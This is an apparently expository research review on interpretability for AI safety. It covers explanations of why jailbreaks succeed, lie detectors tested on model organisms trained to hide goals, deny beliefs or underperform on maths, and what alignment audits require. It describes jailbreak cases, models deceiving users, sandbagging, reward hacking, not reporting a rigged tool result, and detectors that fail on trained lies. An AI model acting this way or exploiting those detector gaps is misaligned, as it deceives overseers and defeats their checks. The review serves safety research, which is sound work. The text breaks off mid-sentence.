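Different jailbreaks may strengthen or suppress different concepts inside a model, and one that works for requests about violence may fail for requests about hacking. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue that each case needs its own explanation, because a global explanation, which covers all jailbreaks at once, can miss these differences. They also want each explanation to contain as few changes as possible, so that a person can understand it.

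The LOCA method starts with a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak that gets the model to answer the same request. It then searches for a small set of internal changes that makes the model refuse the jailbreak too.

The first step is to match tokens between the two prompts. Activation patching needs a position to copy from, but a jailbreak can be much longer than the plain request and have a different structure. LOCA repeats or skips tokens from the plain request until the two lengths are equal, then pairs the tokens in order. The fixed tokens after the request are the same in both prompts, so LOCA pairs them directly.

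Next, LOCA ranks possible changes. It uses directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers can often interpret a direction by looking at the texts that activate it most. For each token $i$ and direction $v$ in one layer, LOCA estimates how much a patch would change the KL divergence between the next-token distributions for the two prompts:

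$$d(i,v) = \left[\nabla_{h_i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_o \,\|\, P_j)\cdot v\right]\left[(h'_i - h_i)\cdot v\right]$$

Here $P_o$ is the distribution after the plain request and $P_j$ is the one after the jailbreak. The vector $h_i$ comes from the jailbreak at token $i$, and $h'_i$ is the matching vector from the plain request. The left bracket is how fast the divergence changes as the activity moves along $v$, and the right bracket is how far the patch would move the activity in that direction. If the divergence falls by 0.5 per unit and the patch moves the activity by 2 units, the estimated change in divergence is −1.

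LOCA then patches the token and direction with the most negative estimate. It copies only the part of the activity along that direction and leaves the rest of the jailbreak's vector unchanged.

After each patch, LOCA runs the model again, recomputes every estimate and chooses the next change. Recomputing matters because the effects of changes can overlap. Two patches might each lower the divergence by 1 when applied alone, but have the same effect, so that adding the second to the first lowers it no further. A method that ranked all the changes only once would choose both.

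On Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA restored refusal after about 6 changes on average. The average was about 9 for Gemma 3 27B, 10 for Qwen3-8B and 12 for Gemma 2 2B in the layers where LOCA worked well. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt because neither was designed for this task, often failed even after 20 changes. Both methods average part of their estimate over all tokens and choose every change at once. Versions of LOCA that did the same also performed worse, which suggests that LOCA's advantage comes from treating tokens separately and updating the estimates.

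In one case study, a jailbreak that told Llama to act in a special mode obtained instructions for illegally acquiring firearms. In layer 11, strengthening a direction that is active after harmful requests and weakening one that is active after requests for computer code were enough to restore refusal. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak suppressed a concept tied to refusal and made the request resemble harmless programming.

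The explanation was less clear in layer 3, where restoring refusal took five changes. The first weakened a direction with no clear meaning, and the last *strengthened* one that is most active on harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja say they probably could not interpret that last direction correctly. The causes identified in the two layers also differ considerably, even though the reply is the same. The two sets of causes might be successive stages of one process, but the experiment doesn't show a connection between them.

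LOCA also worked about as well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the tokens in the request at random. The patches may therefore be adding a general signal that the request is harmful, rather than undoing the jailbreak's effect on particular words. Kumar and Ahuja similarly suggest that most tokens in the plain request carry much the same safety information.

A change may also restore refusal by outweighing the cause of the failure without reversing it. Something similar may have happened in the bracket-closing task that Rai and colleagues studied.

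### What the first token leaves out

LOCA's most important limit is that it compares only the first token of each reply. A refusal and a harmful answer can begin with the same token, and then LOCA has almost no difference to reduce.

Kumar and Ahuja describe two such cases, in which every reply began with "I". In one, the model began its answer to the jailbreak with a sentence of refusal and then complied. In the other, the "I" at the start of the harmful answer was a Roman numeral. Their main test counts refusal as restored when the reply's first token matches that of the original refusal, so both cases would pass before LOCA changed anything.

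The mathematics of KL divergence shows how much this leaves out. The divergence between two distributions over whole replies is a sum over positions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions over replies to the two prompts, $T$ is the length of a reply, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. LOCA uses only the term for $t = 1$. Suppose both replies always begin with "I". After the plain request, the next token is "cannot" 99% of the time and "will" 1% of the time, and after the jailbreak these figures are reversed. The divergence is 0 at the first token and 4.5 nats at the second, so even a perfect match at the first token doesn't show that the rest of the reply matches.

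Kumar and Ahuja found that the refusal and the harmful answer began with the same word in 10.0% of the eligible pairs for Llama and 5.5% for Gemma 2 2B. These pairs are concentrated in a few types of jailbreak, so a researcher can often anticipate them. But LOCA may therefore fail on nearly every example of those types, which an average over all types would hide.

Kumar and Ahuja checked whole replies by having an automated judge grade 50 random Llama cases after all 20 changes. LOCA prevented more harmful answers than the other two methods in every layer tested. This supports the ranking of the methods, but it doesn't show that six changes are enough to turn the whole reply into a refusal. They also noticed that the judge tended to label some harmful answers as harmless.

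Kumar and Ahuja suggest matching the first several tokens instead, which would catch a reply that starts with the same word but soon turns into an answer. It would still miss a reply that complies only after a long harmless opening. Another method is to look for familiar refusal phrases, but *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found such checks less reliable for models that write out their reasoning before answering.

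### Whether the local explanations add up

Jailbreaks might have a general explanation even if each case looks different in detail. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found some evidence of a shared mechanism in four open chat models. For each type of jailbreak, they computed the average difference it made to the model's activity, then subtracted that difference from the model's activity during successful jailbreaks of many types. For every difference they tried, the success rate fell from 100% to below 14% on average, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random vector of the same size. The effect transferred even between jailbreaks that used unreadable strings and jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences.

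Ball and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks share a mechanism, perhaps by making requests seem less harmful to the model. Effective jailbreaks reduced the harmfulness signal in most of the models, but the size of the reduction was not clearly related to how often a jailbreak succeeded.

The transfer may also occur because many different interventions can trigger refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, unclear ones and ones beyond the model's abilities. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them made the model refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it worded the refusals. If subtracting the effect of one jailbreak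 also raises refusal in general, it will stop other jailbreaks whether or not they share a cause.

Joad and colleagues also looked for the internal features behind refusal and found some that all 11 kinds share and others specific to a few. They chose the features by comparing harmful requests that the model correctly refused with harmless ones that it correctly answered, deliberately excluding jailbreaks and mistaken refusals. The shared features help explain how a model refuses, but this comparison can't show whether they fail when it answers a harmful request.

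Predicting failures is a harder test for a general explanation. For *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict from a model's activity whether a jailbreak would succeed. When they left one type of jailbreak out of training and tested the probes on it, mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. The probes transferred consistently better in one of the five models. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt. But a probe could also fail because it learned superficial features of the types it was trained on and missed a cause they share with the new type.

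These results are compatible if jailbreaks interfere with refusal in different ways but all weaken the same late step. Strengthening that step would then stop many jailbreaks. Predicting whether a new one will succeed would still require knowing how it interferes. The persona and roleplay results fit this account well, but the results for the rewording family don't, because its refusal signal was active before the answer.

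Local explanations might also form groups, each with its own mechanism, and work on simpler tasks makes this plausible. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in a multilingual version of the Sara and Courtney task. The circuits grouped first by sentence template and then by language. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a model can use different mechanisms for different examples of one task, and that a single circuit for the whole task blends these mechanisms together. It recommends building each circuit from examples that share a mechanism.

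Kumar and Ahuja found one pattern across their cases: LOCA mostly changed tokens in the request itself in Llama's early layers, and relied more on the fixed tokens after the request in middle layers. This pattern describes where refusal can be restored, but they did not test whether the concepts behind the changes also fall into groups. If they do, a researcher could describe each group from known jailbreaks and test whether the descriptions predict which new ones will succeed. Assigning new examples to the right group is still an open problem, even for the simpler tasks. LOCA can also explain a failure only after someone has found it, because it needs a jailbreak that has already worked.

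## How to tell a lie from a mistake inside a model

When a language model answers a question with "I do not know the answer," the reply is honest if the model doesn't know and a lie if it does. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines 190 replies from Llama-3.3-70B that consist of exactly this sentence, 78 of them lies and 112 honest. The replies come from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models, where a lie is a statement the model believes to be false.

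A circuit could reproduce the model's output perfectly, giving the same sentence all 190 times, without containing anything that separates the lies from the honest replies. An explanation of a lie therefore has to show what the model represents as true and why it outputs something else.

In the sycophancy experiments, researchers could remove the user's opinion from the prompt to find out what a model would otherwise answer. That doesn't work for a model that conceals a goal, because the model lies when asked plainly about its goals.

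### Statements that are certainly lies

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need statements they know are lies and statements they know are honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples are scarce. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a test so that its developer will release it.

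Much deceptive behaviour comes from instinct or habit rather than a plan to mislead. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably closer to the opossum. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning them, so it described applicants of other nationalities in more critical language. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may just have picked up a habit of harsher wording, and we can't tell which from the summaries alone.

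Role-play causes a different problem, because an author who writes a lying character is not lying. One honesty benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The benchmark counts this response as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such a prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

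Prompts can also change what a model believes. After being told that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini was very hard to convince otherwise. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, then "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake. Gemini may have just been following instructions, but Smith and colleagues doubt this because telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had a weaker effect.

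All three problems require working out what a model believes. We can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we know roughly what it wants. We know much less about what a language model wants, if anything, and in a conversation it only produces text, so we have no separate actions to compare with its words.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find each useful but insufficient alone. Researchers could look for any statement the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could rely on the reasoning that many models write before answering. A written plan to deceive is good evidence, but a test labelled this way would count deception as honest whenever the plan was not written down. They could also train a model to hold a known belief and conceal it, but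 they would then have to check that a model trained to deny the belief actually holds it.

Another option is to study models that act as agents, whose actions can contradict their words. Smith and colleagues warn that such behaviour has many possible explanations and that the models of 2025 may not have deceived strategically in natural settings. Agents attempted to mislead people in several incidents in 2026, so there are now more cases to study, but researchers still have to work out what the agents believed. The last option is to hope that detectors built on simple lies also work on strategic ones. They may, but nobody can show that they do without examples of strategic lies.

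### Thirteen models with a belief to hide

Cooney, Africa and Irving combine several of these approaches in *Did you lie?* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute. They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, and they built model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw.

An initial survey of seven existing families of open model organisms found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Many of these organisms were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable about itself even without being trained as a model organism. When the ordinary Llama was asked about four hidden behaviours it did not have, it claimed to have them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

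Cooney and colleagues chose seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations on AI safety questions, doing badly at maths problems in English, or treating the user as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They wrote instructions for each behaviour, recorded a model's answers to about 2,000 questions under those instructions, and had another model lightly edit the answers. They then trained the original model on the edited answers without the instructions. Using two base models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, they made 13 organisms. The fourteenth did not lie consistently enough to use.

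A model organism that believes the user is a woman translates "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine "allée". If the user asks whether it knows their gender, it reasons that it does but should deny it, and then denies it. Cooney and colleagues kept a lie for the test only if the written reasoning clearly showed the belief.

Because the training text included such reasoning, an organism might just be repeating it. A further test therefore put some of the organisms in unfamiliar situations where the belief mattered but the question did not mention it. The gender organisms acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6, compared with 49% for an earlier gender organism by other researchers. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

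Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is circular. Showing that a model believes something other than what it says is a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method has already detected. It would exclude any belief that left no trace in the reasoning.

### How the four detectors work

The chain-of-thought judge is a separate model, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the whole conversation, including the written reasoning, except for any instructions to lie. It rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the model lied, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.

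Like other probes, the Apollo probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Its training data are factual sentences, each preceded by an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The probe learns how the activity differs between the two conditions, and it scores a new reply by averaging over the reply's tokens.

The Did-You-Lie probe uses the model's activations at the token where the model answers yes or no when asked whether it lied in its last message. In the probe's training data, the model is told to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. "No" can follow either an honest answer or a lie, so the probe can't learn to detect lies from the word alone.

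After the model replies, the Unrelated Questions classifier asks it 50 fixed yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the topic. It records the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each question, then looks for a pattern in the 50 differences that is typical of lying. It doesn't use the model's internal activity.

Cooney and colleagues first tested the detectors on trivia questions, using 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models. The correlations between accuracy and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

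Part of this trend in the judge's scores reflects whether a model writes out its reasoning. The judge scored 0.95 or more on most of the stronger reasoning models, but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.60 on Gemma 3 27B, which answer directly. These scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and of honest replies that the judge classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. When the judge sees neither the reasoning nor the instruction to lie, a false trivia answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

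The other three detectors did much worse on the trained organisms than on prompted lies:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

AUROC is the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest reply. It doesn't depend on a cut-off, whereas balanced accuracy does. Cooney and colleagues set the cut-offs so that each of these detectors flagged 1% of ordinary replies. On the trained organisms, the Apollo probe still ranks a lie above an honest reply three times out of four, but its cut-off is wrong for them. Cooney and colleagues also found that the code released with the original Apollo probe did not set the cut-off as its paper described. When they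 corrected this, the share of lies the probe caught on one test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Some of these drops appear even without training a model to lie. When Qwen 3.5 27B received the gender instructions as a prompt, without being trained to lie, the Apollo and Unrelated Questions detectors were already near chance. Something about this kind of lie makes them fail, whether it comes from a prompt or from training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably caused its lower score on the trained one.

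The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms. But the organisms had learned to write out their hidden beliefs, and Cooney and colleagues had removed the lies whose reasoning did not show those beliefs. The judge would probably do worse on a model that lies without writing down why.

### A larger probe with more varied training

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the research organisation FAR.AI, had better results on some of the same organisms. The researchers trained their probes on 163,016 conversations of 28 types, while the Did-You-Lie probe had been trained only on questions about cities. The text of these conversations generally shows whether the last statement is false, as when an assistant misreports the result of an earlier search. The researchers could therefore label many examples without investigating any particular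 model's beliefs, but the probes had to generalise to hidden goals, which a conversation may not reveal.

Their most complex probe is a small transformer that uses activity from six layers and every token of the last exchange, while the Did-You-Lie probe uses one layer and one token.

They tested it on seven of the existing organisms and on an eighth that they trained themselves. Each organism answered questions about its own hidden goal and about the goals of the others. The same denial could be a lie from one organism and an honest answer from another, so the wording alone could not show whether it was a lie.

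| AUROC | Four AuditBench-style organisms | Two gender organisms | Maths organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| FIBS probe, reasoning kept | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| FIBS probe, reasoning removed | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Across the seven older organisms, the FIBS probe with the reasoning kept has a median of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The larger probe design accounts for about 0.09 of this gap, even against the best of Hollinsworth and colleagues' single-layer probes. They did not separate the effects of the other differences, which include the training data, the questions and the honest replies used for comparison. They also used only the Qwen 3.6 organisms, while the Did-You-Lie figures average over both base models.

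When the reasoning is kept, the text the model has just processed states the hidden goal. When the researchers removed the reasoning and asked "Did you respond truthfully?" instead, the FIBS probe lost its advantage on the gender organisms and fell further behind on the maths one. Its clear improvement is on the AuditBench-style organisms. The comparison is still uneven, because the Did-You-Lie method lets a model reason before it answers yes or no.

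A much simpler method did about as well as the FIBS probe without the reasoning. It compares the probabilities of "No" and "Yes" when the organism is asked whether it responded truthfully. The median AUROC across all eight organisms was 0.91 for both. An organism can answer "Yes" every time and still give "No" more probability after a lie, so in these cases the output distribution contains about as much usable evidence as the probe found inside the model.

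The maths organism was the hardest to detect. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the model's underperformance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without such a reminder the model may not believe it has the hidden goal. But this is less likely because they kept only denials where the model stated the goal in its reasoning. The example may also have created a contradiction within the conversation, which the probe was trained to find. If a detector's failure can count as evidence that the model had no belief to hide, it becomes hard to show with any test that the detector failed.

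The eighth organism shows that a belief can depend on the situation. It steers customers towards a fictional cloud company, but only when its instructions describe the user as an enterprise customer. The probe caught 94% of its lies to enterprise customers, at a cut-off that flags 2% of honest replies. When the model told free users that it had no such goal, the probe flagged 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona active for free users may "believe" this, which would make the denials sincere.

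### What the probes respond to

A probe can be accurate on one test because it has learned to detect something that merely accompanies lying in that test. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such shortcuts by having three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The paper avoids the role-play problem by defining a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant.

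In Llama 3.3 70B, the Did-You-Lie probe separated the characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones with an AUROC of 0.90. But the two kinds of answer also came after different instructions. When the researchers placed both after the same character's instructions, the average AUROC over all 15 characters fell to 0.33, so the probe usually scored the true answer as more likely to be a lie than the false one.

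One reason may be that the true answer breaks character. To test whether probes confuse lying with disobedience, von Klinski and colleagues asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is true but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is false but in the right one. Almost every earlier probe tended to rate the true answer as the lie. The researchers then trained a new probe partly on cases where the instructions require a false answer, and it averaged 0.98 over the same 15 characters. They expect other shortcuts to remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for specific shortcuts but only 0.17 when true and false answers shared a character's instructions.

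The wording of a reply is another shortcut. In the Liars' Bench subset that contains denials of knowledge, nearly all lies are denials, so flagging every denial gives an AUROC of 0.92 without using any internal activity. Al Zami and colleagues found that directions computed from deceptive role-play mainly tracked this wording.

To remove it, they put the same denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The average difference in the model's activity between the two sets gives a "knowledge direction". On replies with identical wording, this direction separated lies from honest denials in two of the four models, and narrowly in a third. It is closer to what we need to explain a lie, because it measures whether the model has the answer. It isn't yet a reliable detector. With cut-offs that flag 1% of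 honest answers, none of the six detectors the study compared caught half of the lies in any model.

A probe can also fail to detect information that the model contains. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained only on compliant contexts scored near zero at a model's last layer, while probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts separated true from false perfectly. This held even for a model trained with rewards to answer falsely.

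### Reading a state and explaining a statement

All of these detectors read the model's internal state. A good one indicates that the model probably believes something other than what it said. It doesn't show where the belief comes from, what made the model conceal it, or whether the signal affected the reply. Even a tool that describes internal activity in words, such as a natural language autoencoder, only reads a state unless a researcher also tests what that state causes.

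An explanation of the gender organism's denial must identify what makes "I don't know your gender" more probable than "You are a woman". A researcher could test such an explanation by changing one part of the model at a time. Replacing the model's representation of a female user with that of a male one should change "allée" to "allé" in the French translation but leave the denial in place. Weakening whatever represents the secrecy rule should make the model reveal the gender. If changing the activity that a probe responds to affects neither the translation nor the denial, that activity may accompany the lie without causing it. Neither Cooney and colleagues nor Hollinsworth and colleagues report such an experiment.

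The studies that do intervene are more limited. In a small test, Al Zami and colleagues found that steering a model with a direction from deceptive role-play made it less likely to disclose a hidden fact. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) combines interventions with the logit lens to study Llama-3.1-8B when a user tells it to lie about the capital of Australia. The lens shows the lie partly forming in the middle layers, at the fixed tokens between the question and the reply. Pandey found attention heads that sycophancy and instructed lying share, so some of this may apply to other false statements. But researchers already know why a model tells an instructed lie, whereas an auditor looking for a hidden goal has to find the reason.

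A detector works on new lies only if they share some signal with the lies it learned from. To show how lies could lack a shared signal, Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often makes a certain kind of attack. No component of the program represents that attack, because each move comes from a general search. If deception worked like that, a researcher might be able to explain each lie individually, but no probe would catch them all.

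An auditor can learn more from a detector's alarm than from a clean result. With cut-offs that flag 2% of honest replies, the FIBS probe without the reasoning caught a median of 40% of the organisms' lies. At those rates, if an auditor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model is lying about a goal, an alarm raises that chance to 95%, but a clean result only lowers it to 38%. If lies are rare, even an alarm leaves a lie unlikely. It raises a 1% chance to about 17%, which justifies a closer look at the model but is far from enough to conclude that it lied.

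Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors add useful evidence to an audit, from a strong hope, that they support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has this goal". At the rates above, lowering that chance from 50% to 5% would take about six clean results, provided they were independent. Results from repeated questions to one model are unlikely to be independent. The FIBS probe missed 95% of the maths organism's lies, so questioning that organism repeatedly could produce a long series of clean results even if it were lying.

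An explanation takes much more work, and so far researchers have mostly explained lies that they requested themselves. But it can help an auditor decide where else to look. A clean result from a conversation with a free user is weak evidence of how the cloud-company organism treats enterprise customers. An explanation that traced the sales behaviour to the line about the customer's status would show which conversations to test next.

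## What an alignment audit needs an explanation to cover

Auditors ask different kinds of questions, and an explanation that answers one may be useless for another. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) gives examples such as whether a model's written reasoning determines its answers, whether the model is gaming its grader on a particular input or trying to do the task, and whether it has an objective it would deny. An auditor who answers these questions might make three claims, about how the model does something, why it produced a particular output, and what it will not do in use.

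### Three claims

An explanation has the least to cover when it supports a claim about how a model does something. An auditor might report that a model refuses harmful requests by recognising the harm and then turning that recognition into a refusal. The auditor has to identify both steps and intervene on them to show that they produce the refusals. The explanation can leave out jailbreaks if the report limits the claim to plain requests.

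To explain a particular output, an auditor has to find out what caused it and why the model didn't produce the alternatives. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. An account of how Opus does arithmetic would explain how it could get 491, but not why the tool's result had no effect or whether Opus meant to mislead the user. An explanation of this output has to cover both numbers, but it doesn't have to apply to other prompts.

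A claim that a model will *not* do something in use is much harder to support. To report that a model won't break into real companies' computers, an auditor needs an explanation that covers untried inputs and every part of the model that could produce an attack. Testing alone gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, about 3/n after n clean tests, and only for inputs like the ones tested. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton studied rare outputs, hopes to do better. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the structure a model learns in training, even if no test has produced one. This is still a research programme, and auditors can't use it yet.

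### The case for broad coverage

Audits are mostly concerned with failures. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring should detect. An explanation built from a model's successes can leave out the causes of all three. For example, the published IOI circuit gives the correct answer in most of the cases GPT-2 small gets wrong, so it can't help a researcher diagnose those errors.

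Researchers can explain failures individually, as LOCA does for jailbreaks. Such explanations are enough to diagnose a failure, but someone has to find it first.

Claims of absence provide the stronger argument, because they depend on everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose that on some prompt a model gives a harmful reply with probability $p$, and a circuit meant to explain it does so with probability $q$. Sorting all replies into two groups, harmful and harmless, cannot increase the KL divergence between the model and the circuit, so

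$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_M\,\|\,P_C)$$

If $q$ is one in a million and the divergence is 0.002 nats, as it was for the right answers in the 100-prompt example, $p$ can be as high as 1 in 2,500, which is 400 times $q$. To guarantee that the model's probability is at most double the circuit's, the divergence would have to be below about 0.0000004 nats on every prompt the claim covers.

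A close match on the tested prompts doesn't guarantee a match elsewhere, either. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) studies transcoders, simpler networks trained to imitate one layer of a model. The layer in its example computes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. Olah made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the transcoder's training data. The transcoder then learned a feature, absent from the original layer, that recognises this whole list and outputs it. Olah warns that such a substitute may behave differently from the model on unfamiliar inputs. His note is preliminary and the example is tiny, but an auditor who inspected the substitute would be looking at a mechanism that the model does not use.

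Broad coverage would also be valuable if researchers could get it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that developers can currently discover a jailbreak only by trying prompts until one works. He argues that if people could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge a model has.

People who would not require broad coverage can reply that no other safety method gives this kind of guarantee, and that developers have other ways to limit harm. When Claude models broke into real systems during several cybersecurity tests in 2026, a configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's assessment, the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Developers can isolate a model without explaining it, but the protection lasts only while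 the model is isolated, and most customers want a model that is connected to other systems.

### The case against requiring it

Complete explanations of large models have proved hard to produce, and two leading teams have changed their approach. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now tries to directly solve safety problems that suit its particular skills, and measures its progress with experiments. One reason, which Henry (2026) quotes in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, is that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models acting as agents in complex environments and reasoning at length. One influence, according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, was Anthropic's work on whether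 Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding a model's mechanisms by breaking it into interpretable components. It now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey reports that explaining a model completely has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is working better.

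He also gives reasons that concern the models more than the methods. Auditors rely heavily on a model's written reasoning, which may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers also have more incidents to investigate, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

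Supporters of broad coverage can reply that if complete explanations are out of reach, auditors should make narrower claims, because the difficulty of a full explanation doesn't make a partial one sufficient for a broad claim. The two teams' decisions are compatible with this, since neither team has stopped studying failures. Lindsey lists finding the causes of unwanted behaviour as one of his team's main directions, and that requires explanations that accounts of success tend to leave out.

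Many errors have nothing to do with safety, which is another argument against requiring broad coverage. Nobody is harmed when GPT-2 small writes "Courtney" instead of "Sara", and an auditor with limited time has more important things to explain. But an error's importance may not be clear until someone explains it. A model that ignores a tool's result may be deceptive or may just be relying on its own arithmetic. Reporting deception as a mistake is worse than reporting a mistake as deception, which may lead the developer to spend months on the wrong problem.

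A narrow finding can also be useful on its own. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task. Goodfire built probes that detect it in real time. Activation probes are also the first layer of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The remaining layers are a model-based reviewer, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally human responders.

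An alarm of this kind can be useful without a full explanation of what triggers it. But a probe covers only the behaviour its makers had in mind, and when it doesn't fire, that is evidence that the behaviour is absent only to the extent that someone has measured how often the probe misses it. That miss rate can change greatly from one setting to another, as it did for the lie detectors that worked on prompted lies but failed on trained ones.

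The last argument is that scientists often explain an idealised system and leave out whatever disturbs it. The usual formula for a pendulum's period ignores air resistance but is still a good explanation of how a pendulum keeps time. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky similarly separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker actually says, which also reflects lapses of memory and attention. By analogy, the rule about dropping the repeated name could be GPT-2 small's competence at the task, and the model's errors could be failures of performance.

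The pendulum analogy supports studying successes first, but it doesn't help much with an audit, because what a model does in use is performance. Someone who wants to know when the pendulum will stop has to include air resistance. The analogy also assumes that the disturbance is separate from the mechanism, which isn't always true of language models. When a model checks a solution by comparing its digits, the same attention heads that detect one error miss another.

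### Turning internal activity into text

Auditors rely mainly on text even when they can look inside a model. In its assessment of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic used tools for looking inside the models but trusted the models' written reasoning and their answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have the most experience interpreting such text.

Most of the internal methods described so far require a researcher to suspect something in advance. A probe needs labelled examples, and activation patching needs a pair of prompts. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, need neither and can describe a model's internal activity without being given a specific question.

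It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbaliser, receives a vector from the residual stream at one token and one layer. The vector takes the place of a word in the verbaliser's prompt, and the verbaliser writes a few short passages describing it. The second model, the activation reconstructor, reads only this text and tries to rebuild the original vector. If $h$ is the original vector, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ the average over many texts, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

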